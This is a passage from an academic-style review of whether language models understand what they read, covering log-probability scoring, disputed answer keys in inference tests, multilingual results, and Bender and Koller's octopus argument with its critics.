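log *P*(*t*₁ … *t*ₙ) = log *P*(*t*₁) + log *P*(*t*₂ | *t*₁) + … + log *P*(*t*ₙ | *t*₁ … *t*ₙ₋₁)

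A log probability is zero or negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the text. To use it on a yes/no question, the researcher computes the log probability of the statement and question followed by "Yes", then of the same text followed by "No". Everything before the last word is the same and cancels out, so the comparison depends only on which answer is more probable.

Suppose that the right answer is "No" and that a model's probabilities for the first word of its reply are these made-up ones:

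| First word | Probability | Log probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| No | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| Yes | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| Anything else | 0.20 | – |

If prompted, the model will most likely start with "The" and may go on to write "The context does not say", which a strict grader would mark wrong. If we compare only the log probabilities of "Yes" and "No", the model's answer counts as right because "No" is higher by 1.10.

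With the same probabilities, a model can favour the right answer to every question and still answer inconsistently. If it may choose only between the two words and picks at random according to their probabilities, it will say "No" three times out of four. It will then give the same answer three times in a row on only 44 percent of such questions (0.75³ + 0.25³). At temperature 0 it would always choose "No". Rakshit and colleagues did not measure stability because they think it depends largely on temperature. They add that a model may take a repeated question as a hint that its previous answer was wrong.

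Llama 2 assigned the right answer a higher log probability than the wrong one on all 40 items, whereas its accuracy was 66 percent when Dentella and colleagues prompted it. A constant bias toward yes or no can't explain the perfect score, because half of the right answers are yes and half are no. The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model is insensitive to who did what to whom.

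However, the log-probability results don't cancel the prompted failures, because someone who uses a chatbot gets the written reply. The measure counts a small difference in probability as much as a large one. A model could also solve these items with grammatical patterns alone, by checking whether the text contains "kissed Mary" or something equivalent, without forming anything like a situation model. The log probabilities do show that some of the wrong replies came from a failure to turn information into an answer, not from a lack of information. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* found a similar gap between models' internal activity and their ratings of stories.

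### Was Mary kissed?

One item begins "Cleo kissed Alice and Alice was kissed by Mary", and adds that Mary kissed both Cleo and Alice. The question is whether, in this context, Mary was kissed. The text reports that Cleo kissed Alice, that Mary kissed Alice and that Mary kissed Cleo. Each possible answer depends on what the reader adds:

| Answer | Assumption |
|---|---|
| No (the answer key) | The text mentions every kiss |
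| Yes | Alice or Cleo kissed Mary back |
| The text doesn't say | None |

Answering "yes" to the question about Molly is a gap-filling inference, since it rests on knowledge of how people usually kiss. Neither "yes" nor "no" is certain. Dentella and colleagues acknowledge that some people might read "kiss" as mutual and answer yes.

According to Rakshit and colleagues, 40 percent of the items ask about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people often do to each other. They found that such verbs cut the odds of the expected answer to about a fifth for people who could reread, and to about an eighth for Gemini and Bard. Llama 2's log probabilities also favoured the expected answer less strongly on these items. The same questions were harder for both people and models, which suggests that some of the errors come from the questions themselves.

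But a model can support a defensible answer with faulty reasoning. Mixtral answered "yes" to the question about Mary and explained that she might have joined in when Cleo kissed Alice, but never mentioned that anyone might have kissed her back. An earlier version of the reply, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), calls this a sound justification, which seems generous. The same version objects that Llama 2 got no credit for answering "no". Llama's explanation was that Mary received the kisses and therefore was not kissed, which is backwards. Both explanations confuse who kissed whom, though one model's answer matched the key and the other's didn't.

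Some of the original marking was wrong. Falcon correctly answered that Molly had laughed at Andrew but got no credit. Mixtral also got no credit for replying that it was unclear from the text whether Molly hugged John, although Dentella and colleagues' rule was to accept long replies that contained no clear error.

To check the marking as a whole, Rakshit and colleagues asked 350 people to judge the 840 long replies, with at least five judges for each item. They changed a mark only if at least 80 percent of the judges disagreed with it. This turned 191 wrong answers into right ones and 54 right answers into wrong ones, a net gain of 137 right answers, or about 16 percentage points. For 38 percent of the replies, the judges didn't reach 80 percent agreement either way. The new marks aren't definitive either, because people misread a fair share of these items themselves.

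### The same test in twelve languages

Leivada and other researchers have since extended the test. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, translated the questions into 11 languages and gave them to 480 people, 40 for each language, and to three newer models. All answers had to be one word. These are the estimated accuracies for half of the languages:

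| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Italian | 94% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Chinese | 97% | 89% | 86% | 73% |
| Greek | 94% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

People did significantly better than the models in 34 of the 36 comparisons. The exceptions were GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian. The original case against models also rested on their lower stability, but this time the stability results were mixed. Grok-3 was more stable than people in nine languages and DeepSeek-V3 in seven, while GPT-4o was less stable in most.

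Moskvina and colleagues suggest that the low accuracy may reflect deeper structural limitations. They do not address the objections about mutual verbs or rereading, and they still mark uncertain answers such as "unclear" as wrong. None of the three models they tested was a reasoning model like those that scored 100 percent in English.

The differences between languages are hard to reconcile with a limit on what text can teach. Japanese text is no less connected to the world than Spanish text, so such a limit should affect both. Yet GPT-4o almost matched people in Spanish and did little better than chance in Japanese. Moskvina and colleagues offer more ordinary explanations, including how much text a model has seen in each language and how its tokenizer splits words. Translation may also have made some items harder for models, though evidently not for people.

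### The octopus under the sea

The philosophical argument for a limit came before these experiments. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that no system can learn meaning from form alone, that is, from words without any link to what people use the words for. They illustrate this with two people, A and B, who live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the messages. One day it cuts B off and answers A in B's place.

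Small talk goes well. Then A describes how to build a catapult for coconuts and asks what B thinks of it, or writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with two sticks. The octopus has never come across a coconut, a stick or a bear. Bender and Koller think that it would have nothing useful to say, and that A would eventually notice. Set out as premises and conclusions, the argument is roughly this:

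1. The meaning of an expression is a link between its form and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate.
2. A system trained only on text has access only to form.
3. Form by itself doesn't contain the link.
4. So a system trained only on text can't learn meaning.
5. People constantly have new things to communicate, and answering them reliably requires meaning.
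6. So a sufficiently sensitive test would eventually expose the system.

Steps 1 to 4 are about what meaning is, and steps 5 and 6 are about behaviour. Someone could therefore accept the conclusion of steps 1 to 4 and still expect a model trained on text to pass every reading exam.

Bender and Koller support the third premise with a second example. They imagine a system that learns all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing website GitHub without ever seeing what any program does. They argue that it would be unfair to ask this system to run a program, because its training data lacks the necessary information. They also cite research showing that Dutch-speaking children don't learn German from watching German television, and that children learn words better when an adult is paying attention to the same thing as they are.

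### Replies to the octopus

Real text contains more than the octopus example suggests. Much of the code on GitHub comes with tests that list the output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller accept that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognize them. They say such a system has partial access to something beyond form. They also say their argument does not apply to systems trained on reading comprehension questions, because that data specifies how pieces of text relate in meaning.

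This exception matters for inference questions because the web is full of reading exercises with answers. Developers also train chatbots on questions and on people's ratings of replies, and a rating gives some information about whether a reply did what the person asking wanted. At least four of the seven models that Dentella and colleagues tested had training of this kind. So, strictly speaking, the octopus argument doesn't predict how well those models should do, although they cite it in support of their conclusion.

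Guerzhoy (2024) objects to the third premise in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*. Astronomers also began with observations they didn't understand and came up with several wrong theories. A preference for simpler theories can help pick out the better ones, and an octopus could likewise look for the simplest world that would explain the messages. For example, it might notice that some words become more common at certain tides. Guerzhoy acknowledges that this example is a kind of cheating, since the octopus can feel the tides. But conversations about physics contain constants such as π, which might give the octopus somewhere to start without any shared experience. Guerzhoy also notes that, unlike the astronomers, the octopus can't influence what it observes while it only listens, which may affect how fast it learns.

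The behavioural prediction has failed in one case. Bender and Koller showed that GPT-2, a model from 2019, couldn't do simple arithmetic, and argued that no pure language model could. Guerzhoy points out that language models have since learned to add. Michael (2020) reports in *To Dissect an Octopus* that GPT-3 got the same arithmetic prompts right within months, and that it gave passable advice about the bear after careful prompting.

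Michael doesn't think this refutes the argument, because the octopus was meant to illustrate what is missing from the training data. The claim is only that some test would expose the system, so passing any given test doesn't disprove it. This also makes the claim very weak. No result on an inference question could contradict it, and a failure on one does little to confirm it.

Other papers trace the disagreement to how understanding is defined. *The Singleton Fallacy* credits Bender and Koller with clearly defining understanding as getting from an expression to the speaker's intent, and complains that other critics rely on intuition. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that this definition rules out systems that handle only form. Under a broader definition, the question is open. *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic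 datasets?*, summarizing the debate, cites Piantadosi and Hill for the view that models do acquire relevant aspects of meaning. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* goes further and argues that language models can serve as plausible models of how people understand language.

### What each view predicts

Shultz and colleagues take the opposite view from Bender and Koller. Following a tradition in psychology, they measure comprehension by whether a reader can answer questions, draw correct inferences, ask good questions, summarize, and detect anomalies and contradictions. They call inference and generalization "signatures" of genuine understanding, and because GPT-4 showed both, they conclude that it understood the texts. But they grant that experience outside text may matter for some abilities. They suggest that causal reasoning might require acting on the physical world, as infants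 do long before they can read.

By their list of abilities, a model that notices nothing wrong when a vegetarian orders a cheeseburger has not fully understood the story.

Mahowald and colleagues (2024) take a middle position by separating language skill from the thinking people do with language. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* describes formal linguistic competence as the ability to model patterns of grammar, words and text, and functional competence as the ability to use language for goals in the world. According to *Eight challenges in developing theory of intelligence*, Mahowald and colleagues judge models strong in formal competence and weak in functional competence. Mahowald also co-wrote the reply to Dentella and colleagues.

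Some evidence suggests that fluent language and reasoning develop separately. *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs’ Representations* followed one model through its training. The model began to write well-formed prose between 5 and 13 billion tokens of training, but its scores on mathematics, world knowledge and commonsense reasoning didn't show a matching jump. This is consistent with a model becoming fluent without also learning to reason, although those tests may just be too hard to register early progress.

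None of these positions comes with exact predictions about reading questions, but each suggests some:

| Position | Inference questions | Main-idea questions |
|---|---|---|
| Text can't teach meaning (Bender and Koller) | Text-only models fail sooner or later, most likely on gap-filling inferences about new physical situations | Models fail when the point depends on why the author is writing |
| Inference is a sign of understanding (Shultz and colleagues) | Better models with more knowledge improve on all kinds | Models that infer well also summarize well |
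| Language and reasoning are separable (Mahowald and colleagues) | Models master pronouns and passives first, and training in reasoning helps with the rest | Summaries read smoothly before they are reliable about what matters |

The perfect scores of o1-mini and GPT-5 fit the last two rows better than the claim that statistical learning can't produce such answers. They don't show which of the two is correct, because both allow for improvement after training in reasoning. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues' comparison of human and model summaries gives some support to the separable view, since raters preferred the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude for coherence but those by people for faithfulness. Bender and Koller's position is the hardest to check against current models, because few of them have learned from form alone.

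### What one wrong answer can mean

Suppose that a model reads the bakery passage and replies that the text doesn't say why Marta ordered flour at the end of June. There are at least four possible explanations, and each would lead to different results in further tests:

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| A limit of learning from text | The mistake survives more text, more practice and better prompts, but disappears when training includes something besides text |
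| Too little training | Practice on other implied facts corrects it |
| A poor prompt | Different wording corrects it, or the right answer already has the higher log probability |
| A disputed answer key | Careful people also say that the passage leaves the reason open |

The wrong answer by itself barely changes the odds between these explanations. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a limit against a poor prompt, after seeing the result, are

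(odds before) × *P*(result | limit) / *P*(result | poor prompt).

If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.9 under both a limit of learning from text and a poor prompt, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. Suppose the model fails again after the tester rewords the prompt. If that second failure had a probability of 0.9 under a limit but only 0.2 under a poor prompt, the odds of a limit relative to a poor prompt rise by a factor of 4.5. But too little training would also make a second failure likely, so rewording the prompt doesn't help distinguish it from a limit. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to a whole benchmark. A thousand wrong answers can all have the same ordinary cause if they were produced with one prompt and marked with one answer key.

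Main-idea questions raise the same difficulty, especially with the answer key. A model that gives the loss of the assistant's job as the main idea may have condensed the text badly, or it may have read the passage as a labour inspector would. Asking what the summary is for would help distinguish these two cases, whereas more training data would not.

Michael gives another reason why failures can mislead. A model trained to continue web text will tend to write what usually comes next, whether or not it is true. People are more likely to write "pigs fly" than "pigs walk", and an accurate model of text would reproduce that habit. A model that completes a sentence falsely may therefore have relevant knowledge that the task does not require it to use. This applies less to chatbots, because developers train them to answer questions, but it is a serious problem for conclusions drawn from older models.

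People can also dispute what right answers show. At a 2015 meeting, someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who had helped propose a test of commonsense pronoun inferences, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She replied that the test would then not be what its makers had thought it was. Systems later scored over 90 percent, and researchers did find shortcuts in the test. But as Michael points out, anyone who always responds to success this way has ruled out all possible evidence against their view. A critic who thinks that learning from text has a limit should predict which new questions a text-trained model will fail, and then accept the result.

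The most direct experiment would train two models on the same text and also give one of them pictures or interaction. If only that model learned to make certain inferences, and the text-only model still failed after much more text and practice, that would be strong evidence of a limit to learning from text. The test questions would have to be new to both models and have answers that careful readers agree on.
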